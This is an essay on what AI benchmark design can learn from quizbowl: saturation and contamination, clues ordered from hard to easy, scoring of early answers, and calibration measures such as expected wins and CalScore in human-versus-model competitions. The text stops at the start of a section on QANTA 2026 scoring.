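# Lessons from quizbowl for AI evaluations that resist saturation

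## Saturated benchmarks and how quizbowl works

Quizbowl is a team quiz, played mostly in American schools and universities, whose long questions begin with obscure clues and end with obvious ones. An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. People who run quizzes for very good players and people who test AI models both need questions that separate the best from the nearly best, but benchmarks become less able to do this as models improve. Since about 2012, a group of computer scientists has used quizbowl questions to test question-answering programs, and some of them argue that the rest of the field should copy the way quizbowl players write, score and edit questions.

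### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. A well-known example is MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many academic subjects. It was once hard for language models, but by early 2025 the leading ones scored above 90% (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). When all the leading models score that high, a one-point lead may come from luck or from a few questions whose official answer is wrong.

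Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common this is. They took 60 text benchmarks and looked at the five best published scores on each. Their index starts from the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅. They divide the gap by its standard error, SE, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that length:

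R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the gap is small compared with chance, R is close to 0 and the index S is close to 1. S falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The finding that about half of the benchmarks are saturated depends a good deal on one technical choice. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the study calculates the standard error with the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. With the actual number of questions, the order of the benchmarks from less to more saturated hardly changes (the rank correlation is 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band out of the study's five. The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and a small number of questions, although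 the simple trend with age was modest and not statistically significant.

When scores crowd near the top of a sound test of a clearly defined skill, it may just mean that the models have learned the skill. Crowding can also depend on the scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single tries, or about 0.85 on Akhtar and colleagues' index. The same prompts showed larger differences between these five when a model had to succeed every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a prompt, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

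A score can also rise for reasons unrelated to skill, such as contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Language models learn from web text, and most benchmarks are public, so a model may recall an answer from training instead of working it out. The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret, but how much this helps is disputed. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 were private, which is too few to show that secrecy is useless. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, doubled the weight of private test material in its overall index to 40% to make the index harder to game. In the same update it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as saturated. Both positions can be right, since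 hiding the questions may prevent cheating without stopping honest scores from bunching together.

The other reason is pattern matching, in which a system reaches an answer from familiar wording without using the facts the question is meant to test. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, give an example from SQuAD, a popular benchmark in which a system reads a paragraph and answers questions about it. One question begins by asking which country, along with Canada and the United Kingdom, did something. A system can answer without the rest of the question, because a search of the paragraph for "Canada and the United Kingdom" turns up the answer, Australia, next to them. They also cite experiments in which researchers shuffled the order of the words and the systems did about as well as before, which suggests that those systems weren't reading.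 This evidence concerns programs from before 2021, which were far weaker than current ones. It shows that badly written questions allow such shortcuts, but it is little guide to how often today's models take them.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The history of Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly AI models improve on benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it to replace tests like MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed. The public set has 2,500 questions, on topics from category theory to hummingbird anatomy.

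In early 2025 the best model that Phan and colleagues tested on the full set, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.0%, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. A newer model, o3-mini, reached 13.4% on the questions without images. Scores were low partly because of the filtering, and Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero mean little, because models sometimes guess correctly. So the exam was at first too hard to rank models with much confidence, which is roughly the opposite of saturation. But Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

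Later scores come from different set-ups. An online copy of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search and running code. By August 2026, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' own testing, on the 2,158 questions without images, was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November 2026, lists that model at 74.2% with tools. Most of the rise from 8% to 74.2% probably comes from the models themselves, since tools added only about eight points for Mythos Preview. But not all of it reflects better knowledge, because the later model could look things up.

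Web search creates a problem similar to contamination, because a model can find the answers while taking the exam. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions, had another model read all the transcripts, and regraded as wrong any answer that clearly came from such a site.

The exam is not yet saturated by the definition above. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.7%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%, and the fourth-placed model is 17 points behind the first. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives a saturation index of about 0.04, using the top four scores instead of the required five. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists a revised version, HLE-Diamond, among the tests in its index.

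### A quizbowl match

Two teams, usually of four, sit with a buzzer in front of each player. A moderator reads a tossup, a question of several sentences. Any player may buzz, which means interrupting and committing to an answer. Under the usual rules, a correct answer earns ten points. A wrong interruption loses the team five points and shuts the whole team out of that question. The moderator then reads the rest of it to the opponents, who can safely wait for the easy clues. The team that answers a tossup correctly also wins a bonus, normally three related questions worth ten points each. Teammates may confer on a bonus, and the other team can't buzz in.

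*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a tossup on *The Magic Flute*. The first clue is only that the opera's librettist appeared at the premiere as a character who asks for a glass of wine. Someone who knows that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the words and played Papageno can buzz immediately. Someone who knows the plot will recognise the padlocked mouth or the series of trials a little later. The last clue, called the giveaway, names Mozart and describes an enchanted woodwind instrument, and by then nearly everyone in the room knows the answer. All of these players know the opera in some sense, and a written exam that asked them to name it would give them the same mark, whereas the tossup ranks them by how early they can answer.

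Players must also decide after every word whether to buzz in, since they risk the penalty if they guess but may lose the question to a bolder opponent if they wait until they are certain.

Don Reid, a Canadian, sketched the format after returning from the Second World War, inspired by morale-building entertainment for troops. It reached American radio in 1953 as *College Bowl* and moved to television in 1959. Granada, a British broadcaster, copied it as *University Challenge*, at first without permission. The modern game developed outside television, as organisations such as the Academic Competition Federation and National Academic Quiz Tournaments turned it into an academic contest with strict standards for questions. Rodriguez and colleagues cite figures showing that by 2020 about 40,000 high school students, 10,000 younger pupils and 3,200 college students were taking part.

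### Why the buzzer in *Jeopardy!* is different

The American television quiz *Jeopardy!* also uses buzzers, but they don't work until the host has finished reading the clue. A contestant who presses early is locked out for a fraction of a second, which is usually long enough for a rival to buzz in. By the time the buzzers open, every contestant has heard the whole clue and several may know the answer, so whoever presses fastest gets to answer. This makes good television because viewers can hear the full clue and play along.

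It also suited Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on Jeopardy! in 2011. The two men had to watch for a light beside the game board that told them the buzzers were open, while Watson received an electronic signal. As Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, Watson had first choice of the questions and the humans competed for the rest. Watson still had to produce correct answers, which was a real achievement. But its margin of victory reflects both knowledge and reaction time, and the two can't be separated using the final score. Rodriguez and colleagues base this argument on the game's rules and equipment; they don't estimate how many clues were decided by speed alone.

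Speed still matters in quizbowl when two players recognise the same clue at the same moment and race to the buzzer. According to *Pyramidality*, an entry in the quizbowl community's reference work QBWiki, long questions keep such races to a minimum by offering many clues of different difficulty.

### The leaderboard as a trivia tournament

The Watson match was openly a game, and Boyd-Graber and Börschinger argue that ordinary AI research is one too, though researchers don't admit it. Tournaments and benchmarks both produce a ranking of those who answer the questions. Tournament organisers write questions, or pay others to write them, by a certain date. They advertise the event, keep the questions secure until the day, collect everyone's answers and declare a winner. Players then use the old questions to practise for the next event. Researchers who make a benchmark pay crowdworkers for questions,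 publish a paper that advertises the result, and put up a leaderboard, the public table that ranks systems by score.

If that is right, a benchmark should be judged as players judge a tournament, by whether the better contestant reliably wins. Most questions don't help with this, because either every system can answer them (the capital of Poland) or none can (the oldest north-facing kosher restaurant). The ranking depends on the questions that a good system gets right perhaps half the time. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger complain that benchmark makers give these questions no special care, whereas quizbowl editors spend most of their effort on them.

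The comparison has limits. A tournament finds a winner among the people present, but companies and governments also use benchmarks to judge whether a model is good enough for some purpose. A ranking can't settle that, because the best of five systems may still be unfit for the job. Quizbowl players also write new questions and give last year's to students as practice material, while a leaderboard may keep the same questions in use for years. This may be the most important difference, since saturation is closely associated with a benchmark's age in Akhtar and colleagues' regression.

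Trivia writers have a well-tested procedure for showing that one contestant is better than another, but Boyd-Graber and Börschinger also concede that these writers understand neither what ordinary users want to find out nor which questions are hard for computers. Quizbowl writers learn what is obscure by watching people play, and a fact that few people remember may be easy for a machine trained on much of the web.

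This work offers three methods that address different weaknesses. Graded clues, which run from hard to easy in a tossup, help separate bunched scores because two systems that both reach the right answer can still differ in how much help they needed. Adversarial writing makes up for what trivia writers don't know about computers. People write questions while watching a model's answers and look for ones that the model gets wrong but informed people get right, which also exposes pattern matching. Question statistics help identify questions that contribute little. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' properties together from right and wrong answers, can pick out the questions that separate strong systems and flag those that look broken. None of these methods keeps a published question out of the next model's training data,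 so addressing contamination requires a steady supply of new questions.

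## Writing questions whose clues run from hard to easy

According to Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, the writer of a tossup first chooses the answer and then assembles clues that lead to it.

### From the answer to the giveaway

The answer should be something most of the players have heard of, because the difficulty is supposed to come from the clues. For a tournament aimed at new college players, *Jerry Vinokurov's Guide to Writing Questions* recommends answers that about 90% of them have heard of. The philosopher Herbert Spencer meets this standard, but his book *Social Statics* doesn't. For harder tournaments, the guide recommends looking through old question sets for topics that have often been an easy or medium part of a bonus, since these are probably ready to be tossup answers.

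The writer then collects facts, preferably from books, journals and lecture notes, and ranks them by how many of the expected players know them. In an example from an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, more people know that Herman Melville wrote *Moby-Dick* than can name Captain Ahab, and fewer still know of the novel *White-Jacket*. The ranking involves guesswork, and according to QBWiki, the right order may differ a good deal from person to person.

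Two equally obscure clues can also favour different people. *How to Write Questions*, a guide from the University of Washington's quizbowl club, compares two clues about Melville. One gives the title, publisher and date of *Mardi*, an early novel that few people read. The other describes a passage in *Moby-Dick* that contrasts the narrator's quiet habits with Cato throwing himself on his sword. The club prefers the second clue because it favours someone who has read the book, whereas someone who has memorised a list of titles can get the first.

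Each clue must also point to one answer without help from the others. "This artist painted *The Large Bathers*" fails because Cézanne and Renoir both have a famous painting of that name. A writer can fix it by adding that trees form a triangle above the bathers, or by saying that the artist isn't Renoir. The question's first sentence must make clear what kind of thing the answer is, usually with a phrase such as "this opera" or "this author".

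Order matters within a sentence too. The rule in *Subash Maddipoti’s Tips on Question Writing* is to describe something before naming it. If a clue about Thomas Hardy's *The Return of the Native* opens with the name of its hero, Clym Yeobright, anyone who has seen the name on a list can buzz at once. Describing him first as a former diamond merchant who is losing his eyesight gives people who have read the novel a head start.

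The tossup ends with the giveaway, which Quizbowl at UW says at least 80% of the intended players should be able to answer. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* essay allows up to two hours to write and edit a question, whereas Vinokurov thinks a writer who needs an hour is doing something wrong. At an hour each, a set as large as Humanity's Last Exam would take 2,500 hours of skilled work.

### What each buzz on *The Magic Flute* shows

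The tossup on *The Magic Flute* from Rodriguez and colleagues has five main clues.

| Clue, in paraphrase | What a correct buzz here suggests |
|---|---|
| At the premiere, the librettist played a character whose dying wish is for a glass of wine | The player knows that Schikaneder wrote the words and played Papageno, or recognises Papageno from the wine |
| This character learns that he should ring bells to summon the woman he loves | The player knows Papageno's part in the story |
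| Near the start, a man falsely says that he killed a serpent and gets a padlock on his mouth | The player has probably seen the opera or read a full synopsis |
| Tamino must pass a series of tests to rescue Pamina from Sarastro | The player knows the main plot, or has memorised the characters' names |
| Mozart named the opera after an enchanted woodwind instrument | The player has heard of the opera |

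The first three clues are about Papageno, whom the question never names. (The man with the padlock is Papageno, not Tamino, as Rodriguez and colleagues have it.) "Tamino" is the first word in the question that a player could have learned from a list of characters, so buzzing before it is much better evidence that the player knows the opera than buzzing after it.

The giveaway is partly a riddle, since a player who knows very little about music can turn "enchanted woodwind" into "magic flute". Vinokurov advises against giveaways that need this sort of lateral thinking. This one does little harm to the ranking, because anyone who knew more had four earlier chances to buzz.

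A late buzz is weaker evidence about what a player knows than an early one. A player who waits for the padlock clue may have suspected the answer at the glass of wine but not wanted to risk five points, so the timing of a buzz depends on willingness to take risks as well as knowledge.

### Why one graded question does the work of several

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a tossup gains over right-or-wrong marking by separating players who both reach the answer. Sort the players into groups by the clue at which they first know the answer, with one more group for those who never do. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of all players, the chance that two players picked at random fall into different groups is

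D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Right-or-wrong marking sorts players into only two groups. If 90% of players answer correctly, D, the chance that two randomly chosen players get different scores, is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18. Its maximum is 0.5, when exactly half answer correctly. Suppose instead that a tossup has five clues and each clue enables another 20% of players to answer, so that everyone has the answer by the end. D is then 1 − 5 × 0.04, or 0.8. The tossup separates four out of five pairs of players, while right-or-wrong marking would give them all the same score.

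The tossup is still not as good as five unrelated questions, because all its clues are about one opera and a Mozart enthusiast has an advantage on every one. A test therefore needs many tossups to cover a subject fairly.

One program can beat another on the hard early clues but lose to it once the easier clues are included. Rodriguez and colleagues tested BERT, a language model from 2018, against a keyword search through old quizbowl questions. Given the first sentence of championship tossups, BERT answered 9.3% correctly and the search 6.2%. Given the whole tossup, the search led by 54.5% to 47.0%. A benchmark that used only complete questions would have ranked the search first and not shown BERT's advantage on the hardest clues.

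### Faults that spoil the ranking

A stock clue is a clue writers have used so often that players memorise it. Many old tossups on Michael Faraday mentioned his apprenticeship to a bookbinder, and Eltinge points out in *Quizbowl Lexicon* that this has nothing to do with his research. A stock clue is harmless near the end of a tossup, but at the start it gives people who have studied old questions an advantage over people who have studied physics.

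Programs benefit from repetition in the same way. In one championship tossup that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, every model correctly answered "Mughal emperors" after the first sentence, though this would normally be very hard. The sentence described a ruler commissioning miniatures for a book of tales, and a question in the training data had described the same thing in similar words. To avoid repetition, Vinokurov recommends searching the archive of past questions before using an opening clue, which is also a reasonable way to look for contamination.

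Misleading openings do more damage, because they can rank a weaker player above a stronger one. Players call a deliberately misleading clue a hose. Eltinge's example describes George Washington's career at length and then asks for the name of his wife. The first player to recognise Washington buzzes, answers wrongly and loses five points, while an opponent who recognised nothing can still answer.

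A clue that is true of several answers can have the same effect by accident. If a clue fits both Cézanne's *Large Bathers* and Renoir's, a player who has heard only of Cézanne's buzzes confidently, while one who knows both has to hesitate. The guide *How to Write Good Questions* describes this as punishing knowledge, since a player who thinks of more possibilities has more to rule out.

A sudden drop from hard clues to easy ones is called a difficulty cliff. Quizbowl at UW illustrates it with a tossup on Benedict Arnold that begins with three of his lesser-known military exploits, then jumps to the hero of Saratoga who defected to the British. Apart from a few specialists, everyone recognises Arnold at the same moment, so whoever buzzes fastest wins. Suppose 5% of the players answer at each of the first four clues and the remaining 80% answer at the fifth. D falls to 0.35, which is worse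 than for a plain question that half the players can answer.

Well-ordered clues can produce the same race if they are packed too tightly. The club's example is a tossup on Fidel Castro in which players hear the next clue before they have time to think about the last one.

QBWiki's *Difficulty cliff* treats cliffs as less serious than transparency, where players can work out the answer without knowing the facts in the clues. Vinokurov describes buzzing on a tossup about Grimm's law without understanding its technical terms. The first sentence mentioned exceptions and sounded like linguistics, and Grimm's law was the obvious law of linguistics. Likewise, a tossup that begins with "this Romanian sculptor" is nearly always about Constantin Brâncuși, whatever the clues are. A model that has read thousands of old tossups could presumably make the same guesses.

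### Checking the order after play

Quizbowl at UW suggests that writers draw a graph of each clue's difficulty against its position in the tossup. For a good tossup, the graph looks like a descending staircase. Before anyone has played the tossup, the graph shows only the writer's estimates of difficulty. During play, scorekeeping software can record the exact word at which each player buzzes. Editors can then plot the share of players who have answered correctly by each clue, and for a good tossup this line climbs in fairly even steps.

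A flat stretch means that those clues didn't help any more players answer. If the line is flat at the bottom, the opening clues may be too obscure for these players, and clues that no one knows can't help rank them. If it is flat in the middle, the clues there are probably about as hard as the one before them, and the writer should replace some with easier facts. A difficulty cliff appears as a steep jump in the line. If the jump comes late, the tossup needs more medium-difficulty clues before it. If it comes early, an easy clue was placed too soon, and everything after it is nearly useless for ranking players.

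According to QBWiki, an analysis of the 2018 ACF Regionals, a college tournament, found that some tossups had the smooth buzz curves writers want, while others had spikes where players had raced to buzz. Correct buzzes in the first quarter of a tossup were rare, even though many top players took part. The statistics page *horse race* covers a tossup from the 2024 edition that ends with the Kentucky Derby. Two players answered it correctly at the 19th word. At seven sites, every room answered it correctly, but the average buzz at those sites came between the 96th and the 119th word. The opening picked out a few very knowledgeable players. The late averages suggest that the middle separated players much less, though an average can hide a spread.

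A correct buzz ends the question, so match data don't show when the other players would have known the answer. With a model, a researcher can ask for an answer after every clue, even once the model has got it right. Accuracy can then fall as well as rise from one clue to the next. Rodriguez and colleagues saw their programs reach the right answer, abandon it and return to it later, so one of their measures gives credit only from the point at which a program stays right. If many models abandon a correct answer at the same clue, that clue is misleading them, even if people find it helpful.

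### Whether models find the same clues hard

Clues ordered by what people know may not run from hard to easy for models. Boyce-Jacino and DeDeo (2018), in *Opacity, Obscurity, and the Geometry of Question-Asking*, analysed *New York Times* crosswords and *Jeopardy!* clues and found two separate sources of difficulty, the rarity of the answer (obscurity) and the indirectness of the clue (opacity). All the clues in a tossup share one answer, and therefore the same obscurity, so their relative difficulty depends on how well known each fact is and how indirectly the writer puts it.

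Indirect wording used to be a serious obstacle for machines. IBM built separate components into Watson to interpret the question in a *Jeopardy!* clue and to handle puns. In 2018, *What can AI do for me* still listed wordplay such as the "enchanted woodwind instrument" among the things that people could solve in quizbowl. But *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) argues that understanding such language is the part of the problem that AI has since solved most thoroughly. An early clue that is hard only because of its oblique phrasing may therefore slow people down much more than it slows current models.

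Rare names can give models an advantage. A tossup about the clarinet from Rodriguez and colleagues opens with a solo in the overture to Verdi's *Luisa Miller*, then lists other pieces. Their best program answered correctly well before any human player, while people were guessing violin, oboe and flute. This is only one example, but it makes sense that a program trained on text would link an obscure title to an instrument more easily than most people can.

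*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the winning entry in QANTA 2026, a quizbowl competition for AI systems. The entry used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for tossups. Rare names, unique events and specific quotations were much better guides to the answer than descriptions of a theme or story. When it had only a general description, the model tended to give a closely related but wrong answer, such as Frodo instead of Bilbo or Nick Carraway instead of Jay Gatsby.

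Isolated numbers also made the model buzz too early with wrong answers. Vinokurov tells writers to leave such numbers out because nobody memorises them, so people would ignore a clue that misled the model. These observations come from tuning one system built on an older, small model, and stronger models may not make the same mistakes.

Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, using 3,968 Japanese quiz questions from a mobile game. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 96.6% right when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3% when it did not. When the model saw only the first quarter of each question, its scores fell to 47.0% and 26.3%, a wider gap. Human players scored 41.9% and 40.5%, so Wikipedia coverage made almost no difference to them.

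GPT-4o also got some plain descriptions wrong. One question asked for the portable light used in camping whose name comes from the ancient Greek for "torch". Two-thirds of people answered "lantern", but GPT-4o often answered "torch". The human scores come from players of unknown skill who could buzz before the end, so the overall levels aren't comparable with the model's. The contrast between types of question is more reliable. However, the study sorted questions by their answers, so it didn't directly test the effect of clue order. A direct test would give people and models the same clues, one at a time.

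The right order therefore depends on the purpose of the test. The human order suits comparisons between a model and people, because an early buzz then means that the model knew something few people know. To rank models against each other, researchers would do better to test each clue on a range of models and sort the clues by the results. They would need to revise that order regularly, because it would reflect the weaknesses of the models they tested.

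### Images among the clues

QANTA 2026 added photographs, artworks, maps and diagrams to some tossups. Its guidelines keep the usual order from hard to easy. An expert should recognise the image, but it shouldn't be so famous that it gives the answer away immediately. Clues before the image must work without it, so that a strong player can buzz before seeing it, and clues after it should add to what it shows. Question writers receive only $5 for each accepted question, which can take two hours to write.

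Earlier quizbowl events used pictures and sound more crudely, such as by showing players a series of stills and asking them to name the film. QANTA's *What's a Pyramidal Adversarial Question* advises writers to alternate text and images instead of grouping them. It also recommends cropping, redrawing or annotating well-known pictures, because models may have seen the originals in training.

The advice page also says that neither the text nor the image should be enough on its own to solve the question. This seems to conflict with the guidelines, under which a skilled player can buzz on the text before the image appears. It also departs from the older rule that every clue should identify the answer by itself. If players must combine two clues, a buzz after the second doesn't show which one they were missing.

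The winning system used images mainly to check answers it had already reached from the text. This may mean the text still carried most of the information in these questions, but Das and Provath don't report how the system would have done without the images.

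## Scoring when a system answers and how sure it is

After ordering the clues, testers must score each buzz. A score that rewards early answers measures more than knowledge, because a system can hold back a right answer or commit to a wrong one.

### Two decisions after every word

After each word of a tossup, a player decides what the most likely answer is and whether to commit to it. Rodriguez and colleagues used a separate program for each decision. The guesser lists possible answers with a score for each, and the buzzer uses these scored answers to determine whether to buzz or wait.

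Committing is a bet. With ten points to win and five to lose, a player whose answer has probability p of being right gains on average

10p − 5(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above one third, which is also the rough break-even point in QANTA's *Human Rules* for live matches in 2026. Even without the bonus, the break-even point also depends on the opponents. If they are certain to answer correctly after a mistake, a wrong buzz puts the player's team 15 points behind, so buzzing is better than leaving the tossup unanswered by either team only when p is above 0.6. If they are about to buzz correctly anyway, waiting puts the team ten points behind, so buzzing is better whenever p is above 0.2.

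To apply any threshold, a player needs a good estimate of their own chance of being right. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A system that reports 90% confidence when it is right half the time will buzz too early and lose points, even if it knows a lot. Once one team has answered wrongly, the question no longer tests calibration, because the other team can wait until the end and guess without risk.

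The simplest buzzer in Rodriguez and colleagues' work buzzed as soon as the guesser's top score passed a fixed level. It buzzed far too early because the scores overstated the chance of being right. Their better buzzers also used the gaps between the leading candidates' scores and whether the top guess had just changed. A guesser that keeps switching answers will probably switch again soon, even if its current score is high.

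### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, a quizbowl benchmark for calibration, use ten equal bands. If band m contains nₘ of the N answers,

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

If a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 60 of them are right, the gap for that band is 0.3.

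The Brier score skips the bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in an answer and the outcome g, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − g)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but two systems can have the same ECE and different Brier scores. Suppose two systems each get half their answers right. One reports 50% confidence every time. The other reports 90% on half its answers, of which 90% are right, and 10% on the rest, of which 10% are right. Both have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. Only the second system's confidence is useful for deciding when to buzz.

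The Brier score also rewards honesty, since a system gets its best average by reporting its true chance of being right, but measures that look similar may not. For bonuses, QANTA's *Human-AI Cooperative QA Leaderboard* uses the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome. A system that is right 70% of the time would do better on this measure by always claiming to be certain, for an average difference of 0.30, than by reporting 70%, for an average of 0.42. The leaderboard displays calibration as a percentage, with higher apparently better, and one entry scores 100% without having answered a single bonus part correctly. It presumably reported zero confidence in every answer, which is good calibration but gives a teammate little help.

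### Expected wins

To score early answers, an evaluator has to decide how much credit to give for answering one word sooner. Rodriguez and colleagues based that credit on records of people playing quizbowl.

Their QANTA dataset, which shares its name with the competition, has 119,247 tournament questions from 1997 onwards and 3.9 million records from a practice website that reveals each question word by word until the player interrupts. The records cover only a player's first attempt at each question and leave out anyone who played fewer than 20 questions. On average, players buzzed after seeing 65% of the question, and about 60% of their answers were right.

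Let N be the number of play records, and let Nₜ be the number in which the player had answered correctly by position t, where t runs from 0 at the start of the question to 1 at the end. A system that answers correctly at t gets credit of

π(t) = 1 − Nₜ / N

The credit is the share of players who had not yet answered correctly, or the chance that the system would beat a randomly chosen player to the question. Averaging the credit over all questions gives the system's expected wins.

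Many test questions had no play records, so Rodriguez and colleagues fitted one curve to the records they had and used it for every question. They print the curve as

π(t) = 0.0775t − 1.278t² + 0.588t³

This can't be right. It gives no credit at t = 0, where their own text says that the payoff is highest, and −0.61 at the end, which is impossible for a share of players. Sung and colleagues reprint the same formula. A leading 1 seems to be missing:

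π(t) = 1 + 0.0775t − 1.278t² + 0.588t³

The corrected curve starts at 1 and falls to 0.39 at the end of the question. This fits the play records, in which players are right about 60% of the time, leaving about 40% of questions for someone else to win.

Two systems that both answer every question correctly in the end have the same final accuracy, but they can score differently depending on when they buzz. One that buzzes after seeing 30% of each question scores about 0.92 per question, while one that buzzes at 80% scores about 0.55.

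Researchers can also score a guesser without a buzzer by giving credit wherever its current guess is right. That would credit an answer twice if the guesser dropped it and later returned to it, so the stable variant of expected wins gives credit only from the point where the guess becomes right and stays right.

Using one curve for all questions is a rough approximation. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the curve with what players did on the ten most-played questions in one part of the dataset, and found that it gave too much credit for early buzzes. The curve also ignores how hard an opening is, so a system gets the same credit for recognising a stock clue as for one that hardly anybody knows.

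The best accuracies from 2019, about 9% after the first sentence of a question and 55% at the end, are now only of historical interest. (The text of the paper gives 11% and 61%, but its table of test results and Rodriguez's later dissertation support the lower figures.) The programs could choose only among answers in their training data, which lacked the answers to 18% of the test questions, so none could have scored above 82%. The keyword search beat BERT on expected wins, 38.8% to 31.6%, because BERT's lead on the opening sentences was too small to make up for the questions it never answered correctly.

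### GRACE and CalScore

GRACE applied these ideas to large language models. Six writers and ten editors produced 243 tossups with 1,236 sentences of clues, using adversarial writing against GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Sung and colleagues then held three live competitions with 93 matches, 55 between people and models and 38 between human teams. The competitors were 17 human teams and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mistral-7b-Instruct, a small open model. The matches produced 1,749 records of when teams buzzed and whether they were right.

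Before the match, Sung and colleagues collected each model's answer after every clue and worked out when it would buzz. During the match, the moderator stopped reading at that point and announced the model's guess. A GPT model buzzed once the probability it assigned to the words of its answer passed about 97%. Separately, fifteen players wrote down a guess after every clue for 35 to 40 questions and marked whether they would have buzzed, which let the researchers compare what the players knew with what they were willing to commit to.

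Sung and colleagues also proposed a measure called CalScore, which charges a model more for an error when people don't yet know the answer. At each clue t of a question, gₜ is 1 if the model's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong, cₜ is the model's confidence, and hₜ stands for how many human teams have already answered correctly. The score for the question is

CalScore = 1 − r( average over t of (1 − hₜ) gₜ cₜ )

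Here r is a function that rescales the average, which lies between −1 and 1, to a number between 0 and 1:

r(x) = (σ(x) − σ(−1)) / (σ(1) − σ(−1)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Lower scores are better. When a model is wrong with 90% confidence, the clue counts as −0.72 if a fifth of the human teams have the answer, but only −0.09 if nine-tenths do. The reasoning is that a confident error is most likely to mislead people who don't know enough to overrule it.

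Sung and colleagues describe 1 − hₜ as the share of people who have not yet answered correctly, but they calculate hₜ as the share of the human teams' buzzes so far that were correct. If only one of ten teams has buzzed, and it was right, hₜ is 1 and the clue adds nothing to the score, even though the other nine have not yet answered.

CalScore also rewards exaggerated confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time at some clue does better by claiming certainty than by reporting 70%. And a model that reported zero confidence in everything would score 0.5, which beats all six models that Sung and colleagues scored (lower is better, and the best of them, GPT-4, got 0.588). So CalScore is better read as a measure of how often a model is confidently right before people are, with a penalty for being confidently wrong, than as a measure of calibration alone.

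### Accurate models that buzz badly

Comparing buzzes is more informative than comparing CalScore totals. For most of a question's length, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the right answer more often than three-quarters of the human players did, but most human teams had a better balance of correct to incorrect buzzes. The best quarter of human teams buzzed correctly at more than twice the rate of the best model.

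The written survey suggests that calibration is the reason. When players had the right answer, they were willing to buzz more than half the time on most questions, whereas the models were willing less than 45% of the time. The models were also generally more willing than people to buzz with a wrong answer. As more clues came out, people with the right answer became more likely to buzz and the models less likely. Some of the models' confident guesses were bizarre, such as Fermat's little theorem and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* for a tossup on Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

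GPT-4o's buzzing was clearly worse than that of the strongest teams, but it was good enough to beat most opponents. When Sung and colleagues compared the ratio of correct to incorrect buzzes by subject, GPT-4o was slightly ahead of the human players in every subject, while GPT-4 was behind in all of them. In QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*, which featured the same three models, GPT-4o won 8 of its 11 games against human teams, GPT-4 won 4 of 9, and Mistral won none of 12.

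The models' buzzing thresholds may also have hurt their results. Sung and colleagues chose the threshold at which a model buzzed by maximising expected wins on ordinary quizbowl questions, then used it on questions written to fool models. A threshold that suits easy questions will produce too many wrong buzzes on hard ones. People could become more cautious during the tournament once they noticed the clues were misleading, but the models' buzzes were fixed in advance.

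Newer models answer more questions correctly, but their overconfidence has persisted. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), an article in the University of Maryland's magazine, reports that an AI system answered about 70% of a recent set of quizbowl questions, while people answered about 55%. According to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, people often waited on a tossup about Clara Schumann while AI systems confidently named Liszt or Chopin.

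The system that Das and Provath entered in 2026 was supposed to buzz only when GPT-4.1-mini stated a confidence of at least 90%, but just 72.5% of its buzzes were right. This is only a rough measure of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. It is also weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which may well be better calibrated than this small, older model.

### How QANTA 2026 scores tossups

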